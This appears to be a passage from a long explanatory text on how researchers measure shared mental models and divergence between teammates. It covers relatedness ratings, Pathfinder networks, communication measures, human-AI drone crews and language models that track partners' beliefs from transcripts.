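Here the differences add up to 6. Ratings on a seven-point scale can differ by at most 6, so the largest possible sum for three pairs is 18, and dividing 6 by 18 gives a distance ratio of 0.33. A ratio of zero would mean identical ratings. The correlation is the better measure if the engineer simply avoids high numbers, but the distance ratio is better if he really thinks the concepts are less connected.

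Many studies report a "QAP correlation", which is an ordinary Pearson correlation tested for significance with the *quadratic assignment procedure*. A special test is needed because ratings of pairs that share a concept are not independent. In a list of 14 concepts, each concept appears in 13 of the 91 pairs, so someone who thinks that radio reports hardly matter will give 13 low ratings for that one reason. The procedure shuffles the names of the concepts in one person's ratings, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled ratings seldom correlate with the other person's as strongly as the real ones do, the similarity is probably not due to chance.

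### How Pathfinder turns ratings into a network

Pathfinder is a program that reduces a full set of ratings to a network of the most important links. It works with distances, where a small number means two concepts are close, so it first reverses the ratings. On a seven-point scale, a rating of 7 becomes a distance of 1 and a rating of 3 becomes a distance of 5.

It then keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect path between them is shorter. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, give an example with three concepts, which could stand for the breaker, the line and the crew's safety:

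- breaker to line: 1
- line to crew's safety: 3
- breaker to crew's safety: 5

The path from the breaker through the line to the crew's safety has length 1 + 3 = 4, shorter than the direct distance of 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. In this network, the breaker matters to the crew because it determines whether the line is live.

Adding the steps together assumes that a distance of 4 is twice a distance of 2, but ratings probably support only a ranking. For such data, the program's manual, *JPathfinder 1.0*, recommends a setting that defines a path's length as its longest single step. If the direct link has a distance of 4 and the indirect path has steps of 2 and 3, addition gives the indirect path a length of 5, so the direct link stays. Under the longest-step rule, the indirect path has a length of 3, so the direct link is removed. A separate setting limits how many steps an indirect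 path may have. Researchers who use different settings can therefore get different networks from the same ratings.

Pathfinder can also check whether one person's ratings are consistent with each other. Two concepts that relate in similar ways to everything else on the list should relate closely to each other, and the program calculates how well the ratings fit this expectation. According to the manual, a value below about 0.15 may mean that the person answered inconsistently. Studies of drift need this check because a partner who rates pairs carelessly will seem to have diverged.

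### Scoring the overlap

To compare two networks, Pathfinder divides the number of links they share by the number of different links that appear in either:

similarity = C / (L1 + L2 − C)

C is the number of shared links, and L1 and L2 are the numbers of links in each network. The formula subtracts C because L1 + L2 counts every shared link twice. Suppose each network has six links among six concepts: the breaker, the line, the crew, the hospital, the generator and radio reports. Both networks link breaker to line, line to crew, line to hospital, and hospital to generator. The controller's network also links radio reports to the breaker and to the crew. The engineer's network instead links radio reports to the line, and the breaker directly to the crew. The networks share four links, so their similarity is 4 / (6 + 6 − 4) = 0.5.

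Some of that overlap would occur by chance. Six concepts allow only 15 links, so two people who each picked six links at random would share 2.4 on average, and their average similarity would be 0.26. Pathfinder can subtract this expected value from the observed 0.5, which leaves 0.24. About 12 percent of random pairs would share four links or more, so a similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence here that the engineers think alike.

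The correction depends on the length of the list, so raw scores from short and long lists are not comparable. If the list had seven concepts and the engineers still had six links each with four in common, the raw similarity would again be 0.5. But with 21 possible links, the average similarity expected by chance would fall to 0.18. The corrected score would be 0.32, and only 3 percent of random pairs would score as high. In the manual's example, two networks of 25 concepts have 26 and 25 links, with 14 in common. The correction lowers their similarity only from 0.378 to 0.333.

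An older measure, called closeness, compares each concept's neighbours in the two networks and averages the results. According to the program's website, *Pathfinder Networks*, the developers replaced it because nobody had worked out what values to expect by chance. For a study of divergence, though, the values for single concepts are more useful than either overall score. In the engineers' example, the hospital and the generator each have the same neighbours in both networks, but radio reports have no neighbour in common, so the researcher should ask the engineers what they think the radio reports are for.

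### Students in a simulator and soldiers in the jungle

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues, 2000) was an early and influential test of whether a similarity score predicts how well people work together. Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how task concepts were related to one another, then did the same for team concepts, and the researchers used a network program to compare the partners' ratings.

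Pairs with more similar models of the task or of the team later showed better *team process*, which is how members work together, including how they coordinate and communicate. They also performed better. Better process was associated with better performance, and once the researchers controlled for process, similarity had no significant relationship with performance. They concluded that process fully accounted for the link between the two.

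The effects were probably small. The meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, discussed below, lists only one study that used the network program UCINET, and it seems to be this one, judging by its 56 teams. The listed correlations are 0.17 with process and 0.14 with performance, presumably averaged over the two kinds of model.

Lim and Klein tested the idea outside the laboratory, on 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army. Each team had a leader and seven or eight soldiers, whom the army had assigned at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the members rated all 91 pairs of 14 statements about *taskwork* (equipment, procedures and tasks), and another 91 pairs about *teamwork* (how members deal with each other). The statements were general, such as "Team members trust each other". Three army captains rated the same pairs, and their average ratings served as the expert standard.

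Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit, carrying out six tasks such as laying an ambush or evacuating casualties. Assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team did each task. Lim and Klein correlated these ratings with each team's average similarity (how well its members' networks matched each other) and average accuracy (how well those networks matched the captains').

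| Correlation with performance | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.29 means similarity accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in performance. The teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors, and which battalion a team belonged to accounted for 29 percent of the variation. After controlling for battalion, taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained a further 19 percent, and teamwork similarity and accuracy a further 10 percent.

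It is harder to tell what accuracy adds to similarity, because people who are all correct must also agree. Teams with high similarity also tended to have high accuracy (correlations of 0.57 for taskwork and 0.53 for teamwork). When Lim and Klein put both measures into one analysis and controlled for battalion, taskwork similarity had a standardised weight of 0.32 and accuracy 0.19, reversing their order in the table. A team with a taskwork similarity of 0.24 instead of the average 0.20 scored about a third of a point higher on the seven-point performance scale. For teamwork, the weights were 0.18 for similarity and 0.21 for accuracy.

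These results are less firm than the paper's summary suggests. Lim and Klein used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and are easier to pass. Even with these tests, teamwork similarity narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once the analysis included accuracy. Judging by the published standard errors, only taskwork similarity would have passed a two-sided test. Lim and Klein cite one earlier study in which accurate teams performed better and two in which accuracy on its own made no significant difference.

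They had also expected similarity to help most when the shared model was accurate, since a team that agrees on the wrong priorities will pursue them efficiently. They found no evidence of this, but with 71 teams they could easily have missed it. Mathieu and colleagues did find this effect for mental models of teamwork in a later laboratory study.

Lim and Klein's similarity scores do not correct for chance overlap. They report the scores for every pair in one eight-man team, calculated both by Pathfinder and as QAP correlations. One soldier's ratings were almost unrelated to his teammates', with an average correlation of 0.02 across the seven pairs, yet his Pathfinder similarities averaged 0.15. The mean similarity for all 71 teams was only 0.20, so typical teammates may have overlapped little more than people whose ratings were unrelated. The captains' taskwork networks, by comparison, had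 an average similarity of 0.71. A score of 0.20 therefore does not mean that teammates shared a fifth of their understanding, though differences between teams could still be meaningful when all the scores are low.

### What 23 studies found

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of 1,511 teams. The similarity of teammates' mental models had an average correlation of 0.22 with team process (17 studies) and 0.33 with team performance (19 studies). Both figures are corrected for unreliable measurement, which tends to weaken correlations. The uncorrected values were 0.20 and 0.29.

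Similarity of knowledge correlates more consistently with performance than with process. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that in most settings the true correlation with performance lies between 0.22 and 0.44. For process, the range is −0.06 to 0.50, which suggests that the relationship depends on something that varies between studies. They examined whether the method of measurement explained this variation.

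| Method of elicitation | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| People's own accounts | 0.29, uncorrected (1 study) | 0.56 (2 studies) |

The results varied in a similar way with how researchers represented the answers. When they used Pathfinder networks, similarity correlated at 0.31 with both process and performance. When they did not represent structure, it correlated at 0.05 with process and 0.32 with performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that a measure must capture how people organise their knowledge to predict how they work together, whereas almost any measure of similarity predicts how well they perform.

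This is a reasonable reading, but it rests on little data. Only three studies, with 116 teams between them, related Pathfinder similarity to process. The −0.05 for questionnaires averages widely differing results, with true values estimated to range from −0.52 to 0.43, so questionnaires may have predicted process in some studies and failed badly in others. The high figure for people's own accounts comes from 47 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against fine comparisons between methods until more studies exist.

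In the meta-analysis, similarity scores based on Pathfinder had a correlation of 0.31 with performance, while scores based on correlations and related measures of consistency had a correlation of 0.16. This gap may have more to do with which teams and tasks the researchers studied than with how they calculated similarity, because when Lim and Klein calculated both kinds of score for the same 74 pairs of soldiers, the two agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88.

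Publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, is unlikely to fully explain the link with performance. It would take 106 missing studies with no effect to pull the average effect down to 0.05. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the question of accuracy, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included only studies of similarity.

### Do different methods measure the same thing?

If relatedness ratings, concept maps and causal maps all measure how similar two people's mental models are, a pair that scores high on one should score high on the others. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* tested this with 96 pairs of students who played a combat flight simulator. After practising together, the students completed all three measures using the same eight concepts, which included "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate".

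The three methods' scores barely agreed. The strongest correlation, between relatedness ratings and causal maps, was 0.26 in the expected direction, so one score accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. Concept maps had no significant relationship with either. The researchers also compared every student with everyone except their actual partner, which produced 18,240 artificial pairs. If the three methods measured the same thing, they should have agreed for these pairs too, but the relationships were even weaker.

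Next they scored both the relatedness ratings and the causal maps with the correlation and the distance ratio, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the arithmetic. Two formulas applied to the same ratings gave fairly similar results, but the same formula applied to different ratings did not. The choice of question therefore matters more than the choice of formula. This makes sense, since "avoid enemy fire" and "protect your teammate" can be closely related without either one causing the other or coming first.

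The students had only just learned the game, and experienced partners might give more consistent answers. They all completed the measures in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the last one. Still, a low score on one of these measures shows only that two people differ in how they relate, order or explain the concepts, depending on the method, which is not enough to show that their mental models differ in general.

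### Limits of a similarity score

In all three methods, the researcher chooses the concepts. If the list omits radio reports, the engineers' different ideas about them will not affect the score. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this research, calls it a central difficulty that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. It adds that the questions may change the mental model being measured, much as a freeze probe may change what people notice.

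Relatedness ratings also take a long time. At five seconds each, Lim and Klein's 182 ratings would take a soldier about 15 minutes, and rating every pair in a list of 20 concepts would take about 16. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus observe that methods like these are least practical in disaster response, military operations and medicine, where shared mental models probably matter most. A shorter list saves time but increases the overlap expected by chance and the risk of omitting an important concept.

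A more serious problem is that a single score can hide a large disagreement, because it averages over every pair of concepts. Suppose two partners give identical ratings to 90 of 91 pairs, but one rates "breaker position" and "crew safety" 7 and the other rates them 1. The distance ratio is 6/546, or 0.01, which is almost perfect similarity. Averaging over a whole team hides even more. The soldier whose ratings were unrelated to his teammates' was on a team with an average similarity of 0.27, above the study's mean. Researchers should therefore look at the pairs of concepts on which partners differ most.

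These studies also don't show that similarity causes good performance. Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' mental models three weeks before the assessment, so the assessment cannot have influenced the ratings. But a team with a capable leader might learn the same lessons and perform well even if similarity contributed nothing. Earlier success in training might also have led team members to agree. A stronger test would randomly assign some teams to training that makes their members' models more alike, then check whether they perform better than teams that spent the same time on other training.

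### What happens when the situation changes?

Relatedness ratings would not reveal that the controller missed the message about the breaker. Each engineer would probably give "breaker position" and "live line" the same rating just after the breaker closed as just before, because closing it doesn't change how its position affects the line. Their networks could be identical, with a similarity of 1, while only one of them knows that the line is live. Changing the formula or lengthening the list would not help, because the ratings contain no information about the breaker's current position.

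Similarity scores can show whether two people would draw the same conclusion from the same fact. If the controller's network links the breaker to the hospital and the engineer's does not, they may disagree about what to do even after she receives his message. Going over the wiring diagram together might resolve that disagreement, but repeating the message would not. A researcher could therefore use a freeze probe to find out which facts the partners disagree about, and a measure of knowledge structure to find out whether they understand those facts in the same way.

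New ratings could detect slower changes, such as a difference over the temporary cable that the field engineer rigs on the third day, but only if the researcher adds the cable to the list. With a list from the first day, the two engineers' scores could stay high even though they understood the network differently.

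## What can be read from the pattern of partners' communication?

A recording of the radio channel might show that a message didn't get through, which ratings of concepts can't show. In the engineers' traffic from 14:25, a listener would hear the field engineer report that he had closed the breaker, and then no reply from the controller.

One theory of teamwork holds that researchers should be studying such exchanges in any case. Nancy Cooke had helped to catalogue ways of measuring team members' knowledge in 2000. Thirteen years later, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, proposed an alternative to comparing what people have in their heads. Their theory makes three claims:

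- Team cognition is an activity. It is something a team does, not a property it has or a product it makes.
- Researchers should measure it at the level of the team, which rules out testing members separately and combining their scores.
- It depends on context, so researchers have to study it in the work itself.

Cooke (2015), in *Team Cognition as Interaction*, gives decisions and assessments of a situation as examples of what teams do as a unit.

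The best argument for the theory is that a team can fail even when its members have all the necessary knowledge between them. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, point out that such a team will probably miss its objective if its members don't coordinate. At 14:25 the two engineers had all the relevant knowledge between them, but one message failed.

The usual objection is that a record of interaction doesn't show which belief is wrong, or whether any is. The controller may have failed to answer because she still thinks the breaker is open, but she may also have heard the message and been too busy to reply, or have seen the change on her own display. A supporter of the theory could say that her private beliefs are irrelevant because the theory is about the team's activity. That position is consistent, but a repair crew about to touch the line has good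 reason to care what she believes. Researchers can also use the measures without accepting the theory, by treating what partners say as evidence about their beliefs.

### Coding what people say

The most direct method is to read a transcript and sort each message into a category, such as a request, an order or a status report. Two people usually do this independently, and researchers check their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

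kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 percent of messages and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) coded the messages sent within 13 teams of four people. Each team steered simulated robots through nine rooms to find coloured blocks and deliver them to a tenth room. The players could not talk or see each other's robots, so they communicated by choosing messages from a menu. In the hardest task, they had to deliver six blocks in a fixed order of colours.

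The coders separated *explicit* communication (orders and requests) from *implicit* communication (information that nobody had asked for). They divided implicit messages into *deliberative* messages, which concerned the blocks the team needed next, and *reactive* messages, which gave other information. "Room A2 contains a yellow block" was deliberative when the team needed a yellow block, while "I am in Room A1" was reactive. Agreement between coders was 0.89 (kappa).

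Observers reach agreement that high more easily when they code short messages chosen from a menu than when they code natural speech, and when they assign simple categories than when they judge quality. In the drone experiment described below, Cooke and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.77 when two observers tagged message types, but only 0.36 when they rated how well the crew had coordinated on a scale from 1 to 5.

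A researcher interested in drift could choose categories that bear on it more directly, such as whether the listener repeats a report back. A list of every report the listener didn't repeat would include the one about the breaker, along with many where the missing reply did no harm.

### The anticipation ratio

People who understand what their partner is doing can often supply information before the partner asks for it. Researchers call this *pushing* information, and they call requesting it *pulling*. The *anticipation ratio* compares the two:

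anticipation ratio = items of information sent / requests for information

Suppose the engineers' traffic over two hours looks like this:

| | Items sent | Requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Second hour | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

If each request got one answer, at least 15 of the 20 items in the first hour were unprompted. In the second hour, every item may have been an answer to a question. One possible reason for the change is that each engineer no longer knows what the other needs.

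Definitions of the ratio vary. Butchibabu and colleagues define it as total communications divided by requests, and say that a value above one means a team pushed more than it pulled. But the total includes the requests, so this version can never fall below one. If every message is either an item of information or a request, it is always one higher than the version above, and the two hours would score 5 and 2. Readers comparing ratios from two studies need to know which version each used.

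Another problem with using the ratio to study drift is that it counts what people send, whether or not anyone takes it in. The field engineer's report about the breaker was unprompted, so it counts as a push. If it was the twenty-first item of the first hour, it raised the ratio from 4.0 to 4.2 just as the partners' beliefs diverged.

The evidence linking a higher ratio to better performance is suggestive. Butchibabu and colleagues compared their five fastest teams with their five slowest, leaving out the three in between. The fast teams had higher ratios on the medium and hard tasks. The published test statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.78 and 0.72 between a team's speed group and its ratio, but leaving out the middle teams inflates these correlations. The hard-task result is also borderline. The reported p-value of 0.012 is below the study's significance threshold of 0.017,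 but the reported t value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.019, which is above it.

Teams also made few requests. In the hard task, they sent about 3.4 messages per block, or 20 in all, and implicit messages outnumbered explicit ones by roughly ten to one, so a typical team made about two requests. One more question would have lowered its score from 20/2 = 10 to 21/3 = 7.

The paper's main conclusion is that good teams send more deliberative messages, which are about what the team needs next. The p-value for that comparison is 0.039, which is above the researchers' own threshold. Their measure of frequency also favours fast teams, because it appears to be messages per second. If two teams each send 20 messages but finish in 120 and 200 seconds, their rates are 0.17 and 0.10. The anticipation ratio does not have this problem, because time cancels out.

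### Latent semantic analysis

Coding takes many hours of reading. *Latent semantic analysis* (LSA) is an automatic way to score how close two pieces of text are in subject matter. It works in four steps:

1. A program counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large collection of texts.
2. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition compresses this huge table to a few hundred dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "breaker" and "switch", end up with similar coordinates even if they never occur together.
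3. The program adds up the coordinates of the words in a message to get a position for the whole message.
4. It compares two messages by the cosine of the angle between their positions, a and b:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the two positions lie in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means the messages are largely unrelated. With only two dimensions, "the breaker is open" might be at (4, 1) and "the generator needs fuel" at (1, 4). Their cosine is (4 + 4)/17 = 0.47.

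Researchers can use these scores to see whether each message stays on the subject of the one before. They can also compare a new transcript with transcripts from teams whose performance they know. If the three most similar transcripts have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and those teams scored 400, 350 and 300 points, the average weighted by cosine predicts a score of 359. This prediction means that the team talks like teams that scored about that much, which may be useful to an instructor but doesn't show whether the team members agree.

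LSA is poorly suited to finding a particular divergence. "The breaker is closed" would have nearly the same position as "the breaker is open", because people use "open" and "closed" in the same contexts. If its position were (4, 2), the cosine would be 0.98, so the engineers could contradict each other on the most important fact of the afternoon and still get an almost perfect score. LSA also ignores word order, so "he told her" and "she told him" differ only in their pronouns. Language models take order and negation into account, and might do better.

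### Who speaks after whom

Flow measures use only who spoke and when, not what they said. The simplest counts how often one partner's message follows the other's. If the controller speaks next after 16 of the field engineer's 20 messages in the morning, but after only 8 of 20 in the afternoon, the proportion drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The controller may be replying less often, or the engineer may have started splitting his reports into several short messages.

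For larger groups, researchers draw a network of who talks to whom. Gonzalez and colleagues describe one made from 90 minutes of communication in a ten-person military command cell. The researchers used its density, among other measures, to draw conclusions about shared SA. Density is the number of links between people divided by the number possible, so if 27 of the 45 possible pairs had talked, it would be 0.6. Density isn't useful for two partners, because a pair has only one possible link. With any number of people, it is an assumption that those who talked have the same picture, and somebody has to check it by asking them.

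*Recurrence analysis* looks for repeated sequences over a longer period. Suppose a researcher notes who spoke in each of six minutes:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Both | Engineer | Both | Engineer | Nobody | Both |

Four pairs of minutes match: 1 and 3, 1 and 6, 3 and 6, and 2 and 4. Two of these matches form a run, because minutes 1 and 2 have the same sequence as minutes 3 and 4. *Determinism* is the share of matches that belong to such runs:

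determinism = matches in runs / all matches = 2/4 = 50 percent

High determinism means that the conversation follows a predictable pattern, but that pattern can be silence. If nobody spoke in any of the six minutes, all 15 pairs of minutes would match, 14 of them in runs, and determinism would be 93 percent.

### Putting an obstacle in the team's way

Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST) tests how a team handles something unexpected. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner judge a team's awareness of a critical change by what the team does about it. A researcher introduces an obstacle, such as a broken communication link, and records who notices it, who tells whom, and who acts. A team does well if the necessary people notice the obstacle and deal with it in time, without involving everybody else.

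In a training exercise for the two engineers, the researcher might make a breaker close by itself. The field engineer can see this but the controller can't, so in a good response he notices and tells her, and she holds back the repair crew. If the response is poor, the record shows which step failed. If he never noticed, he needs a better view of the equipment. If he noticed but didn't tell her, he may not know that she depends on the information. If he told her and she sent the crew anyway, she either missed the message or didn't understand it.

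Unlike a freeze probe such as SAGAT, CAST tracks how information moves through the team and doesn't interrupt the work. But it tests awareness only of obstacles the researcher has planted, so partners could pass every test and still disagree about something else. Obstacles also become less surprising with repetition, because a team that has met three will be watching for a fourth.

### A synthetic pilot on a drone crew

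Cooke and colleagues applied several of these measures to crews that included a computer program. Three crew members flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating by text chat. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft, and a photographer worked the camera. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot information about it, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

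The experiment had 30 crews, ten in each of three conditions. In the first, the pilot was a "synthetic teammate", a program built on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought. In the second, the pilot was a student as new to the task as the rest of the crew. In the third, the pilot was an experimenter who flew expertly and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

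| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates (average) | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries in first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries in last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

The crews with a synthetic pilot did about as well overall as those with a novice, as the difference between their scores (293 and 249) was not significant. The synthetic pilot's crews were slower at getting good photographs, and their scores fell over the five missions, while those of the expert's crews rose. In four missions, technical faults cut off all communication from the synthetic pilot, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates.

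The researchers conclude that crews with a synthetic pilot pulled more information than they pushed. They cite these crews' few status updates, their more frequent repeated requests, and the lack of a decline in inquiries with practice, which the other crews did show. The counts are less clear than this suggests. Repeated requests averaged less than one in every condition. Dividing status updates by inquiries in the last mission gives about 2.6 for the synthetic and novice crews and 2.0 for the expert's crews, so by this rough measure the best crews anticipated least. Updates and inquiries are only two of the eight kinds of message the researchers coded, so this doesn't refute their conclusion, but it shows how much a ratio depends on which messages are counted.

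The expert's crews asked many questions because the script required the expert to ask them. Asking a colleague for something just before it becomes urgent can be good coordination, but it counts against the crew in the anticipation ratio.

The researchers also measured team situation awareness by giving crews "roadblocks", such as a new target that appeared without warning. The odds that an expert's crew would overcome a roadblock were about four times those of a novice's crew and seven times those of a synthetic pilot's crew. The novice and synthetic pilot crews did not differ significantly. This measure resembles CAST, but the published results show only whether a crew overcame each roadblock. They don't show whether a crew failed because nobody noticed the problem or because somebody noticed and told the wrong person.

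The same group later used recurrence analysis on these crews' messages. Communication was most rigid in crews with a synthetic pilot, less rigid with an expert and loosest with a novice. In one example from each condition, determinism, the measure of this rigidity, was 52, 47 and 34 percent respectively. The researchers infer that moderate regularity is best, since a crew needs some routine but has to be able to depart from it. If they are right, performance would rise with determinism up to a point and then fall, so an ordinary correlation is the wrong way to test the measure.

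However, pilot skill also differed among the three kinds of crew, and this would affect performance whatever the pattern of messages. A better test would compare crews with equally skilled pilots. In the synthetic pilot's example, much of the regularity came from minutes when no crew member wrote anything.

### What the partner is thought to be

People also write differently to a teammate they believe to be a machine. In an earlier experiment in the same series, all three crew members were human, but the researchers told some navigators and photographers that their pilot was a synthetic agent. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports from preliminary observations that these crew members ignored the supposed agent and sent it terse messages. In the full results, however, these crews planned less than the others but made more suggestions and communicated more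 predictably.

Only the crew's beliefs about the pilot had changed, not the pilot's abilities. A researcher who saw short messages and few questions might conclude that the partners' understanding of the task had diverged, when the real cause was a low opinion of the partner. Trust could have a similar effect. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied trust together with the pushing of information in the same simulator in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*.

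A third experiment tested how crews cope when the technology fails. In 22 crews, an experimenter played an AI pilot and made scripted mistakes, such as flying on before the photographer had taken a picture. Sometimes a screen went blank instead, and its user had to get the information from a teammate. All the crews pushed more information when the pilot malfunctioned, and the best crews increased their pushing most. They went from 1.2 items a minute when everything worked to 2.0, while the weakest went from 0.9 to 1.5. This result is partly circular, because the researchers ranked the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and the crews could overcome a failure only by communicating.

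These agents were very different from the AI agents of 2026. The synthetic pilot had 2,400 hand-built rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and its teammates had to follow templates when they wrote to it. Their instructions warned that it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area", the name of a target. A modern language model would easily handle that misspelling, so we can learn little about current systems from the pilot's failures of comprehension. The pilot could also ask for what it needed but was bad at anticipating what its teammates would need and when. That weakness may be more relevant, because fluent language doesn't guarantee the ability to anticipate. Experimenters would have to test language-model agents on comparable missions to find out whether they have it.

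Better measures would also help. In 2022 the National Academies committee judged research on people and AI "severely limited" in its metrics for collaborative tasks that change over time.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Researchers disagree about whether good teams should talk less. Butchibabu and colleagues quote one definition of implicit coordination as acting together "without the need for overt communication". On that definition, silence can be a sign of success, since every message takes time and attention that partners could spend on the work. Another definition, which underlies the anticipation ratio, relies on partners telling each other things before anyone asks. In Butchibabu and colleagues' own study, the fastest teams sent implicit messages at a higher rate than the slowest teams, although the measure favours fast teams.

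Suppose the engineers say nothing to each other between 14:30 and 15:00. They may both know the plan and be carrying it out, or the misunderstanding over the breaker may still be unresolved, with neither seeing a reason to call. A recording would be the same in both cases. People don't mention what they believe a partner already knows, so the most dangerous divergences also tend to produce the least communication.

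A record of events makes partners' silence easier to interpret. If no breaker moved during a silent half-hour and the plan stayed the same, there was little to report. If a breaker closed at 14:40 and nobody mentioned it, the researcher can ask both partners about that event. The silence may still be harmless, because the controller could have seen the change on a wall diagram. To use silence as evidence, a researcher needs to know what happened, who needed to know about it, and whether they could have found out without being told.

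## Can a language model detect divergence from a transcript?

Coding a transcript by hand takes hours, which is too slow to warn partners while they are still working. A language model can read each message as it arrives, so in principle it could keep a running list of what each partner believes and raise an alarm when the two lists conflict.

### Four types of discrepancy

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tried this with 20 pairs of people playing a video game. Both players stood on the same virtual tower. The spotter had text descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, while the photographer had strong binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk to find the targets. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

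A language model helped transcribe the audio, and people checked the transcripts. A second model then tracked each player's beliefs, goals and commitments from one remark to the next, looking for four types of discrepancy:

- A *belief contradiction* occurs when one partner believes something and the other believes the opposite. The field engineer thinks the breaker is closed and the controller thinks it is open.
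- An *omission* occurs when one partner's picture lacks something the other believes. The field engineer knows that a fuse has blown, and the controller has no belief about the fuse at all.
- A *false belief* conflicts with ground truth, as the controller's belief about the breaker does.
- An *unsupported belief* is one that neither ground truth nor the other partner's picture confirms or contradicts. The field engineer thinks he heard a transformer humming, and no instrument covers it.

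The types can overlap. For example, the controller's belief about the breaker is false and also contradicts her partner's. If both engineers thought the breaker was open, their beliefs would both be false but would not contradict each other. The five outcomes of paired questions make similar distinctions, but only for facts a researcher has asked about.

The model found 1,447 discrepancies, or about one every 27 seconds of play. The total per pair ranged from 44 to 176. Omissions were by far the most common type, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

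It is hard to say how many of the omissions mattered. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz infer an omission when a person's remarks don't reflect something their role implies they should know. A photographer who hears a description and silently remembers it could look as if he had missed it. The game also gave the players different information on purpose, and some of those differences may have been healthy specialisation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that omissions do most harm when the consequences are irreversible, as they would be for a crew touching a live line.

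The researchers then asked whether a pair's earlier discrepancies predicted its later ones. They used the average of each pair's counts from the first three levels as the forecast for the fourth, so a pair with 22, 18 and 14 discrepancies would have a forecast of 18. Across the 20 pairs, forecasts and actual counts correlated at 0.56.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result. If some pairs always have many discrepancies and others always have few, the forecast will work even though nothing in the early levels causes the later discrepancies. A stable difference between pairs could still help an instructor decide whom to watch. But someone measuring drift wants to know when a pair departs from its usual number of discrepancies, and an average can't predict that. For example, one pair's count was high at first, dropped sharply in the third level and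 rose again in the fourth.

The evidence that these discrepancies harm performance comes from only two pairs. One scored 8 out of 19 points for identifying targets, and the other, in which the model found more discrepancies, scored 5. The paper describes this as a strong correlation, but two pairs that differ on both measures always correlate perfectly, and by chance the correlation would be in the expected direction half the time.

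### How well do models track beliefs?

All these counts depend on the model that tracked the players' beliefs. The paper reports that this model performed at the level of human annotators, but the study supporting this was still under review. An earlier test of older models gives some idea of how hard it is to track beliefs. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used recordings of a search exercise. (Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want.) A director guided a searcher to find and label boxes. The director had an incomplete map and could hear but not see the searcher.

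Six of these dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances, had video from a camera on the searcher's head. Student annotators watched the video and recorded both people's beliefs, goals and commitments after each utterance. Their agreed record served as ground truth. Student annotators and three language models did the same task without the video. A model acting as judge then listed every place where their records differed from the ground truth.

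The judge used the same four labels, but here they mostly describe an annotator's mistakes. An omission, for example, is a belief that the annotator failed to record. The table sums the counts for each type over the six dialogues because a few of the published totals don't match those counts.

| Annotator without video | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | All, per utterance |
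|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3.0 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Students | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1.4 |

The models attributed beliefs to people without evidence much more often than the students did. The students still had many discrepancies, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. If the searcher walks into a different room without mentioning it, neither a person nor a program can tell from the transcript.

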